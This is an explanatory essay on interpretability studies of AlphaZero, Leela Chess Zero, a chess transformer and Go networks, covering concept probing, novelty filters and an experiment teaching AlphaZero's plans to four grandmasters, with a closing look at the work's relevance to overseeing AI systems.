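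DeepMind did not release the network, so outside researchers could not repeat the analysis on it. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, instead applied the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers train by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They used a family of its networks with AlphaZero's design, tested eight concepts and a set of random labels at 12 points in training, and reported a "striking similarity" to the original results. The Leela networks learned to represent check first, and threats to either queen soon afterwards. The replication makes it unlikely that the original results were an accident of DeepMind's training, but it shares any weakness in the method.

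### The order of learning

A readable concept needn't have much to do with the network's judgement, so McGrath and colleagues also ran the analysis in the other direction and tried to predict AlphaZero's value from human concepts. In the simplest version, they used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, which they write as a list d:

v̂ = tanh(w·d + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its worth in pawns. By step 128,000, these figures had settled close to the values beginners learn, which are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

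They then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's broader terms. The weights for material and space were clearly different from zero by step 2,000. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became so only after step 8,000, and grew substantially from step 32,000. Imbalance ended up with almost no weight, which fits its disappearance from the later layers. ChessBase's article on the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), adds that material became less important later in training as subtler concepts became more important, and compares this with how people learn.

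Kramnik assessed the same period by reading 100 games from each of three matches between checkpoints, before he had seen the other results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which in his view valued pieces only crudely and lost material in exchanges. The step-64,000 version then beat the step-32,000 version in 79 games, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety, since the earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks. The version from step 128,000 was better still at predicting which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a piece that its opponent had sacrificed, defended accurately and won with the extra material. The score printed for this last match, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, adds up to only 80 games, so at least one of the numbers must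 be wrong.

His account agrees well with the fitted weights. It is one expert's impression of lopsided matches, but he formed it without knowing the probe results.

Kramnik also thought AlphaZero learned tactics (short forcing sequences) before positional play, which depends on slower advantages. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and each pair of checkpoints played 1,000 games from each set. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, the program gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between steps 64,000 and 128,000, it gained 152 and 123, respectively.

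McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, and it may be weaker than that. Quiet openings lead to more draws, which shrink Elo differences. And if tactics came first, we would expect positional skill to catch up later, but the gap in favour of sharp openings was slightly larger in the second period.

### What the network represents about its opponent

The mate-threat result bears most directly on whether the network models its opponent. McGrath and colleagues labelled a position as a mate threat if the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. A probe's accuracy in predicting this label rose throughout the network. Because the label depends on the opponent's possible moves and their consequences, the network seems to calculate at least one move ahead before any search begins.

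The probes' mistakes support the same conclusion. McGrath and colleagues examined the test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest wrong. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search continues until the captures are over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to allow for the next capture. The researchers say this was the first layer and checkpoint they tried, so they hadn't searched for a striking example.

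They also examined the activations without any labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This technique approximates the 256 numbers for each square as a weighted sum of a smaller set of shared patterns, here 36 per layer. Some patterns made sense when laid over the board. One in layer 3 appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. Others trace diagonal moves for each side, which in the first layer extend no more than three squares because convolutional layers can pass information across the board only step by step, as with ladders in Go. The team could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Some may correspond to ideas that people don't have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* later searched for such ideas.

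So the network has an opponent model in a broad sense, because it represents moves the other side could make. This doesn't mean it has a human model. The rules determine which moves are possible, and a beginner and a grandmaster who reach the same position threaten the same checkmate. A human model would have to represent something like the chance that a particular player overlooks the checkmate, and McGrath and colleagues had no label for that.

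The labels most directly about human behaviour recorded whether the person in the original game went on to capture a piece on a given square. But a probe could predict these labels well just by finding good captures, since people usually play those.

### Openings compared with human history

McGrath and colleagues also asked whether AlphaZero's opening play had developed as human opening play did. They measured the spread of first moves by their entropy,

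H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. White has 20 legal first moves, and if all are equally likely the entropy is 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power H converts an entropy back into a number of equally likely moves.

| Player | Entropy of first move | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps (three runs) | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits | 7 to 8 |
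| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

Unlike AlphaZero, which narrowed its range of opening moves, human players widened theirs over time. In the earliest recorded games, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares (1. e4). The queen's pawn and more flexible openings became popular much later.

The contrast is real, but it supports few conclusions. An untrained network gives every move about the same probability, so its entropy starts near the maximum and can only fall. The human record starts with people who already knew how to play and had learned from each other, and it includes just 135 games from before 1800. AlphaZero's final entropy is also higher than it might otherwise be, because the training games include random noise and randomly sampled opening moves. For similar reasons, McGrath and colleagues warn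 against overinterpreting AlphaZero's late preference for 1. d4, the queen's pawn opening.

For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's opening policy stayed close to uniform. Then, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training time, it fully adopted 1. e4 as a sensible first move. Four of Black's 20 possible replies to 1. e4 are standard among human players. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, their combined probability rose from 20% to 80%. During the same period, many concepts became readable in the network, and mobility began to affect the network's value estimate. Perhaps AlphaZero could recognise a good opening only once it could judge the resulting positions, although the timing alone can't establish that.

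Some of AlphaZero's later preferences seem to be accidents of training. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, White brings out a knight and a bishop to put pressure on Black's centre. Four training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers gave these probabilities for Black's reply:

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
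| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Grandmasters now consider the top two replies about equally good. They long thought the Berlin defence slightly worse, until Kramnik used it to defend successfully against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), Kramnik recalls that engines of the 1990s put White's advantage in the resulting endgame at about one pawn, and that he had to trust his own judgement over their evaluations. Two of the four AlphaZero runs settled on the Berlin, one of them after only about 100,000 steps.

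Each run settled firmly on one of two equally good replies. This does no harm in chess, but in a cooperative game, such arbitrary choices could leave two separately trained programs unable to work together.

### The limits of probing

"Human concepts" could mean concepts that people happen to have or concepts that are human in character. McGrath and colleagues showed that AlphaZero's network has human concepts in the first sense, for a good part of their list. Showing that these concepts are human in character is much harder, partly because people supplied both the concepts to probe for and the chess positions used to test them.

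The labels came from human-written code, so the probes could find only concepts that someone had already thought to program. The positions came from human games, and the set was kept fixed so that any change in a score had to come from the network. But people reach positions that their ideas help them handle, so the concepts may describe AlphaZero's self-play games less well.

Human games also contain misleading correlations. McGrath and colleagues found a first-layer activation that responds to a small group of pieces near the centre of the board. Its inputs cover only the nearby squares, but it correlates with rooks in the far corners because the central group occurs mainly in openings, before the rooks have moved. A probe for rooks in the corners could use this activation even though the activation doesn't detect rooks. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't remove the problem if those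 positions also come from human games.

Partial scores are also hard to interpret. No value of r² marks the point where a concept is present. Stockfish's threats term both detects threats and scores their severity, so a mediocre r² could mean that AlphaZero misses some threats or that it weighs them differently. A low score may also reflect the probe's simplicity. In an earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), Hammersborg and Strümke pointed out that a network is not guaranteed to store its knowledge in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

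Even a perfect score would not show whether the network uses the concept. Changing the position to remove the concept is rarely a clean test, because changing one concept in chess usually changes others. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Altering the network's activations avoids this problem, but may create combinations that the network would never produce by itself. Studies of other engines have gone further in testing whether concepts are used. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), for example, combines probing with behavioural tests on a program that plays the board game Hex.

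McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's network without the search, which accounts for much of the engine's strength. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament in which AlphaZero was rated 2,470 with 400 search steps per move and 1,777 when it played from its policy alone. The probes therefore found human concepts in the network that makes the engine's initial assessments, but they do not show whether people could follow the reasons for a move that the search has changed.

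### A chess transformer whose later layers drift

Training without human data might still make a network's later layers look unfamiliar, even if the early ones look familiar. A more recent study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to support this worry. It probed a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, that plays chess at grandmaster level without any search.

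Lomasov and colleagues took positions from a test suite of 1,500 that experts had sorted by theme, and used six of those themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). They tried three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. In the early layers, the best probes identified the themes with about 80–85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking, and they describe the later layers as "alien".

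A lack of human data can't explain the drift in the model's later layers. Ruoss and colleagues, who built the model, took its training positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion examples, and trained the transformer to reproduce the estimates. The transformer never played against itself or learned to imitate human moves, but human play determined which positions it saw. Human chess knowledge also influenced the labels, because Stockfish 16's evaluation network had learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb.

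The drift may also be less alien than it sounds. The model estimates the chance of winning from a position and a proposed move. Near the output, little beyond that estimate is needed, so a readable record of who controls the centre may no longer be useful. Ruoss and colleagues give their largest model 16 layers and Lomasov and colleagues count 18, so layer 15 is near the end either way.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the themes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorised openings useless. In their summary, they report a 10–20% drop in accuracy and take this as a sign that the model had memorised patterns and lacked real understanding. Their table shows smaller drops, from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging about 7.6. Some loss is unsurprising, since the probes were fitted to ordinary chess and the arrangements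 of pieces were unfamiliar. Probes fitted only to Chess960 did worse still on several themes, but they had just 40 positions per theme to learn from.

AlphaZero, which trained without human data, doesn't show the same general decline. A few of its concepts became harder to read in deeper layers, but most levelled off and stayed readable. How closely a network's later layers match human concepts probably depends more on what those layers have to produce than on whether people played the training games.

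### Why the game may force the concepts

If these concepts don't come from human data, they most likely come from the game itself. Any learner that gets good at chess may have to discover that queens are worth more than rooks and that leaving the king exposed loses games.

The most direct comparison comes from Go. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) applied the same probes to two networks, one trained to imitate moves from 228,000 games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by self-play. They collected 9,524 games with comments by volunteer reviewers, and trained the probes to predict from the position whether the comment would mention any of 30 common Go terms. These labels were closer to human thought than lines of engine code.

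Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a position whose comment used the word above one whose comment didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a stone approaching a corner, scored 0.91 for both networks. "Wall" scored 0.70 for the imitating network and 0.74 for the self-play network. Across all the words, the two networks' scores correlated at 0.97, and the self-play network usually scored slightly higher. Unlike the chess themes in the transformer, the Go terms were easiest to read from the later layers of both networks.

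The imitating network had no advantage, though it should have had one if human concepts came from human games. But the correlation overstates the similarity between the networks, because some words are easy to predict from almost any description of the board. For example, the Japanese term for the opening, *fuseki*, is easy to predict because an opening position has few stones. Such words would produce a high correlation even between networks with little in common. The self-play network was also a much stronger player and received part of the game's history as input, which probably helped with terms that involve repetition.

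Changing the rules gives a different kind of evidence. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess, each with one small change. For each variant they generated 10,000 fast self-play games and fitted piece values that best predicted the results. These are some of their figures, in pawns:

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
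| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

As pawns become more mobile, every other piece is worth fewer pawns, and a queen falls from more than nine to about six. Nobody could have copied these values from human games, because people have hardly played most of the variants. Under ordinary rules, the same method gives almost the textbook values. The values seem to be facts about each game under strong play, which people and AlphaZero found separately. These figures come from game results, not activations, so they show that the regularity exists, but the probes are needed to show that a network has learned it.

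A player can be strong without using concepts. Computers have solved chess endgames with few pieces by working backwards from every checkmate and storing the result of each position. The resulting databases play perfectly but contain no notion of king safety. This method works only because there are few enough positions to store. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters and constantly has to evaluate positions that weren't in its training, so it needs features that carry over from one position to another. People also have to judge unfamiliar positions, so a feature that predicts results across many positions is useful to both.

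This explanation would also predict that people and networks share the concepts that help to win, but differ where the game leaves the choice open, as it does between the two replies to the Ruy Lopez. McGrath and colleagues' list can't really test whether they differ in those cases. Programmers had put Stockfish's terms into the engine because they helped it win, so the list consisted mostly of ideas that any strong player would find useful. It had few, if any, that reflect only how people think about chess, such as which positions they find confusing or which threats they tend to miss.

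## AlphaZero's chess network: concepts that grandmasters lacked

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network for concepts that people had already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead extracted candidate concepts from the network without human labels. They discarded those that human games already seemed to contain and tried to teach some of the rest to four elite grandmasters. Afterwards, all four found AlphaZero's move more often.

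The first version appeared in October 2023. The journal PNAS published a later version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in March 2025. It describes the same method and experiment, adds the raw scores and a breakdown by concept, and discusses the study's weaknesses more openly.

### What would count as a new concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, so it must be useful and contain nothing irrelevant. They test whether a concept can be taught. It carries some knowledge if examples of it help another player, human or machine, solve problems that player hasn't seen. They write M for what machines know and H for what people know, and look for M−H, the knowledge that only machines have.

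"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines superhuman knowledge broadly, including both knowledge that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they do have. A plan built entirely from familiar ideas can qualify if people wouldn't think of combining them in a given position.

Their best-known example of M−H comes from Go. Dean (2026) writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished the commentators. Its engineers estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would have played it, and Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. But that version of AlphaGo had first learned from human games, so an engine trained on human data can evidently still find a move that people would almost never play.

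### From search lines to a concept vector

To find positions that required something AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers compared two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger one should score about 61%. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games where the two networks' policies preferred different moves.

In each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search and took the line (a sequence of moves for both sides) that it rated best. They compared this line with others that the search had explored but rejected because they had a worse value or fewer visits. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero's choice between the two might have been arbitrary.

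Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero's preference usually has a reason, and that some property is therefore more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. To find it, they recorded the network's activations at every position in each line. They then looked for a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation:

minimise Σ|vᵢ| subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ,ⱼ⁻ for every t and j

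Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations t moves into the chosen line, and zₜ,ⱼ⁻ is the list at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off after j moves. At every step, the weighted sum must be at least as high on the chosen line as on the rejected one. Minimising the total size of the weights leaves most of them at zero, as in McGrath and colleagues' probes. The resulting v is the concept vector.

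Suppose a layer had just three activations. One move in, they are (3, 2, 0) on the chosen line and (1, 4, 0) on the rejected one. Two moves in, they are (4, 1, 6) and (2, 1, 7). The first activation is higher on the chosen line both times, so v = (1, 0, 0) separates the lines throughout. Neither of the other activations does so alone, because each is equal on the two lines at one of the steps. (Read literally, the formula would also accept a list of zeros, so a working version has to rule that out, for example by demanding a minimum gap.)

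The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. If a property mattered only to the side choosing the plan, they compared every second position.

A single search produces far fewer comparisons than a layer has activations, so some vector will nearly always fit them, and a fit in one position is very weak evidence of a concept. The researchers then looked for other positions in which the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes, and each can serve as a chess puzzle whose solution is AlphaZero's move.

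### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero

A vector might fit several positions and still be useless, so Schut and colleagues tested each candidate on a weaker player, an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero. This "student" was the latest checkpoint that agreed with the fully trained network, the "teacher", on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. Such a student already plays chess but presumably doesn't know the concept.

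They divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. On the training set, they adjusted the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies,

Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the probability the teacher gives a move, q is the probability the student gives it, and the sum runs over all moves. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical. It becomes large if the student gives little probability to a move the teacher favours. The researchers then checked how often the student chose the teacher's move on the test set, which it had not seen.

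This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Some of the surviving concepts were easy to teach. In the results that Schut and colleagues plot, the student is AlphaZero at training step 16,000. Kramnik thought AlphaZero valued pieces only crudely at that point in training. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student agreed with the teacher on new prototypes about as often as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

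A comparison student was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and improved much less. This control matters because any instruction from a stronger player might help a weak one.

But when both students were tested on random positions, the one trained on a concept's prototypes also did better than the one trained on random positions. That is strange if the student learned only one specific idea from the prototypes. The prototypes may have been better training material in general, perhaps because they came from difficult positions with a clear best plan. The test shows that the surviving vectors pick out instructive positions, but not that each set of positions shares a single concept.

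### Comparing the concepts with human games

People may already know a useful concept, so Schut and colleagues looked for a numerical test of novelty. Describing each candidate in words and asking an expert would not settle the matter, because any description has to use existing chess vocabulary, which makes the idea sound familiar.

They first compared games as a whole. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, passed them all through AlphaZero's network, and put the activations for each set in a table with one row per position. The rank of such a table is the number of independent directions in which its rows vary. Two activations that always rise and fall in fixed proportion add only one direction.

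| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the board) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the end of the main body | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23, the policy layer | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games cover about 5% more dimensions than human games in layer 19 and 3.5% more in layer 23, so the researchers searched those two layers for new concepts. They argued that more varied positions in AlphaZero's games don't explain the difference, because the input ranks are almost equal.

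That check is rather crude. The input's rank counts how many basic features of the board, such as whether a knight stands on a certain square, can vary independently. It doesn't measure how many different combinations of those features occur, and layer 19 responds to combinations. AlphaZero's games could easily contain more unusual arrangements of pieces without raising the input's rank. The extra dimensions may therefore reflect unfamiliar positions, which need not involve unfamiliar ideas. The ranks also don't rule out directions found only in human games, since each set of directions can include some that the other lacks.

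For individual concepts, the researchers used a novelty score. They reduced each table to a set of basis vectors, which are standard directions from which its contents can be rebuilt, and tried to reconstruct the concept vector from each set:

novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Here h₁ to hₖ are the basis vectors from human games, a₁ to aₖ are those from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the respective weights that best reconstruct the concept. Each term is the squared error of the reconstruction. If the error is 0.50 with the human vectors and 0.42 with AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.08, and the concept is slightly easier to express with AlphaZero's vectors.

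Both sets use the same number of vectors, k, because AlphaZero's larger space would otherwise have an advantage. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive at every k they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty filter is probably the weakest part of the argument. The researchers extracted the concept vectors from AlphaZero's games, so we would expect those games to describe the vectors better than human games do, even for a concept that every grandmaster knows. The filter also measures what people have played, not what they understand. A grandmaster might understand a plan but avoid it because it is risky or hard to carry out with little time on the clock, and the plan would then be rare in human games.

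### The lessons with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues' preprint names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Gukesh became world champion in December 2024, Hou is a former women's world champion, and Vachier-Lagrave is a former world champion in blitz, a fast form of chess. Neither the preprint nor the published version identifies which scores belong to which player.

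In the first phase of the experiment, each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the player saw the same puzzles with the lines from AlphaZero's search. In the third, the player tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases.

The players received no names or descriptions for the concepts, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. Chess coaches often teach similarly, using sets of puzzles on a theme. Schut and colleagues refer to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. They hoped that AlphaZero's concepts would fall within this zone for players this strong.

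These were the scores:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | As given in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. In the last row, the preprint's 44% is 7 out of 16. The journal version changes this to 7 out of 15, which is 47%, but still prints the gain as 6 points.

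Both versions give a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player. That total seems to include the first-phase puzzles twice, because the players saw them again during the lesson. Each player attempted only about 24 to 32 different puzzles.

### A bishop move that provokes a weakness

One puzzle shows the kind of idea the players were meant to learn. On move nine, White has a bishop to bring into the game. The grandmaster put it on e3, near the centre, as textbooks recommend. AlphaZero moves it further, to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn one square to h6. The bishop then drops back to e3.

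This loses no time, because each side has spent one extra move. The position is the one the grandmaster would have reached, except that Black's pawn is now on h6. Black soon moves the king to that side of the board, where the advanced pawn has weakened its shelter.

A few moves later, Black's knight moves forward and exposes White's queen to attack by a bishop. White gives up the queen for the knight and then the bishop, trading 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White gets no immediate checkmate and continues developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

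Grandmasters know that a small threat can provoke a weakness and that a queen is occasionally worth sacrificing. It seems unusual, though, to spend two bishop moves preparing a quiet, long-term queen sacrifice that may never happen.

In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a modest queen move that, in one line, prepares a pawn sacrifice close to White's own king. The grandmaster missed that too, and after seeing the solution called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

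Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what makes these two puzzles examples of the same idea. They describe the player as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the position of the pieces and restrain the opponent's plans, which would cover a good part of strong chess. To clarify the concept, they measured how its vector relates to those of known concepts and found links to Stockfish's term for space and to recapturing pieces. These links fit the puzzles but don't narrow the idea down much.

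### Where the lessons failed

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts taught in the study, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues suggest that some concepts may be harder to teach, that the later puzzles may have been more difficult, or that players may have overthought them. Each concept was taught to only one player, so it is impossible to tell whether a lesson failed because of the concept or the player.

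With four puzzles before the lessons and four after, scores could change considerably by chance. If the lessons had taught nothing and every player had a 36% chance of solving each puzzle, the average over both phases, we would expect between four and five concepts to show an improvement and as many to show a decline. Eight showed an improvement and two a decline, but a fair coin tossed ten times gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

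The journal version reports stronger statistics, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a standard error of 0.12. That standard error, an estimate of how much the average would vary by chance across repeated studies, appears too small. Players can only gain or lose whole puzzles, and any combination of eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles has a standard error of at least 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the result would still narrowly pass the usual test of significance.

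The bigger problem is that the experiment had no control group for the grandmasters. When the researchers taught a weaker AlphaZero, they compared concept lessons with lessons on random positions. A grandmaster who has just studied a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may learn to expect quiet, strange moves, and the published version acknowledges that such priming might explain part of the improvement. Schut and colleagues argue that top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for unobvious moves. That is plausible, but Kramnik and his colleagues missed three-quarters of the first set of puzzles, so they had plenty of room to benefit from such a hint. The researchers could fairly easily have controlled for this by teaching a player one concept and testing them on another.

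Kramnik was also an unusual pupil, since he had already studied hundreds of AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues.

Another problem is that an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This standard isn't unreasonable, since AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, but it gave a player whose move was almost as good the same mark as one who blundered. The scores would be more informative if they recorded how much worse each wrong answer was than AlphaZero's move.

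A player can miss a puzzle without lacking a concept. The researchers selected positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so a network only 75 Elo points weaker than the best one missed them too. Some of these positions may require only very long and accurate calculation, not a new idea. The queen sacrifice after the bishop's detour depends on a specific sequence of moves, and a grandmaster who had seen that far ahead might have found it with conventional knowledge.

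The study supports the fairly modest conclusion that AlphaZero favours certain plans these players tended to overlook, and that they overlooked them less often after looking at examples. The players also described several moves as new or unnatural and could explain afterwards what the moves achieved, which adds some support. It is still unclear whether they learned 13 separate concepts or one general lesson about AlphaZero's style.

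Outside researchers can't easily settle the question because DeepMind published the puzzles from the experiment but not AlphaZero's code or games. It also withheld the players' individual answers for privacy.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of training without human games. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blog post, gives the common intuition that engines trained from scratch have no human biases and so might approach chess very differently from us. That may be right, but testing it would require the same search for concepts in an equally strong engine that had started from human games. If that engine contained the same unfamiliar plans, they would come from playing strength rather than from the absence of human games in training.

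### Optimal play and practical play

Schut and colleagues speculate that one reason AlphaZero's choices differ from those of grandmasters is that people have firm expectations about which ideas belong in which positions. AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero moves the queen back and starts regrouping on the other side, even though this is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king. According to AlphaZero's search, no other plan keeps White's advantage.

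Schut and colleagues' other explanation is that AlphaZero and human players make different assumptions about their opponents. In the preprint, they describe AlphaZero as assuming that its opponent plays optimally and knows as much as it does. People don't assume this, and they choose moves that will lead the other person into mistakes. The journal version mentions limited strength, time and energy as weaknesses a human player can exploit.

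The two approaches can recommend different moves. For example, a safe move might have an expected score of 0.55 whatever the opponent does, while a tricky move scores 0.50 against the correct reply and 0.90 against the natural mistake. The safe move is better if the opponent is certain to find the correct reply, but if 40% of opponents make the mistake, the tricky move is worth 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.90, or 0.66. AlphaZero's search can't make this calculation for a human opponent, because it takes the replies from AlphaZero's own policy. Some versions of Leela Chess Zero have been trained to exploit human error in odds games.

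One of the grandmasters raised this point about a puzzle in which AlphaZero advances a pawn on Black's 58th move, objecting to the move on practical grounds. The scoring system would have given no credit to a player who understood AlphaZero's plan but rejected it as the wrong choice against a person, even if that plan would have won fewer games.

When a grandmaster and AlphaZero disagree, AlphaZero may have learned something about chess that the grandmaster hasn't, or the grandmaster may be using knowledge of people that AlphaZero lacks. In the researchers' notation, the second kind belongs to H−M, which they weren't looking for. Their explanation is consistent with AlphaZero having no model of humans, but it is an interpretation of how the engine was trained, and they did not test it by searching the network for such a model.

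### Players who learn from engines

Once people successfully learn a concept from a machine, it is no longer one that only machines have. What counts as a human concept therefore changes over time, and chess players had been changing it for years before anyone tried to extract a concept vector from AlphaZero.

Professionals now routinely prepare with engines, and many players have studied AlphaZero in particular. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed its recurring themes in their 2019 book *Game Changer*. Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013 to 2023, called AlphaZero an inspiration for his change as a player, according to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*. His remark is good evidence that AlphaZero influenced him, though it doesn't show which ideas he adopted. Schut and colleagues cite a 2022 working paper by Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta as raising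 the question of how far human players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas.

Go players have had engines of this strength since 2016. U of T Magazine's *AI Learns Everything It Knows from Humans* discusses whether people will learn from AI in return, and its short answer for Go is "it depends".

The novelty score compares AlphaZero with a particular set of grandmaster games, so more of AlphaZero's ideas would look new against games from 1990 than against a set with many recent games by players who had learned from engines. Probing for known concepts has a similar problem, since a list of human concepts drawn up today may contain some that people first learned from a machine. A firmer test of novelty would use only games from before December 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaZero, though conventional engines had influenced human play long before that.

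### Puzzles, words and science

The study attracted interest in AI safety because it required no human labels. People who oversee a system that has learned things they don't know can't list in advance every concept to look for. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, links the method to Collin Burns's argument that label-free techniques should keep working on superhuman systems, and to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a system to reveal what it has learned when people can't check the answer themselves.

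The results are mildly encouraging for someone who shares Garrabrant's worry that a system trained without human guidance may reason in an alien way. Strong players could understand some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans after seeing a few examples. However, the method could find only concepts that a single sparse vector can represent and that a weaker network can learn from examples. A really alien concept might well fail both conditions, and it would then be among the 97.6% of candidates that the researchers discarded, which also included a lot of noise.

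More recent work has tried to produce explanations in words. In October 2026, Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released Queen, a small language model attached to a network from Leela Chess Zero. The Leela network evaluates the position, and the language model takes that network's activations as input and generates a move with reasons. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives Queen's Elo rating as 2,697, compared with 2,987 for the Leela network alone. Without that network, the language model had a rating of 514 and lost all 32 games.

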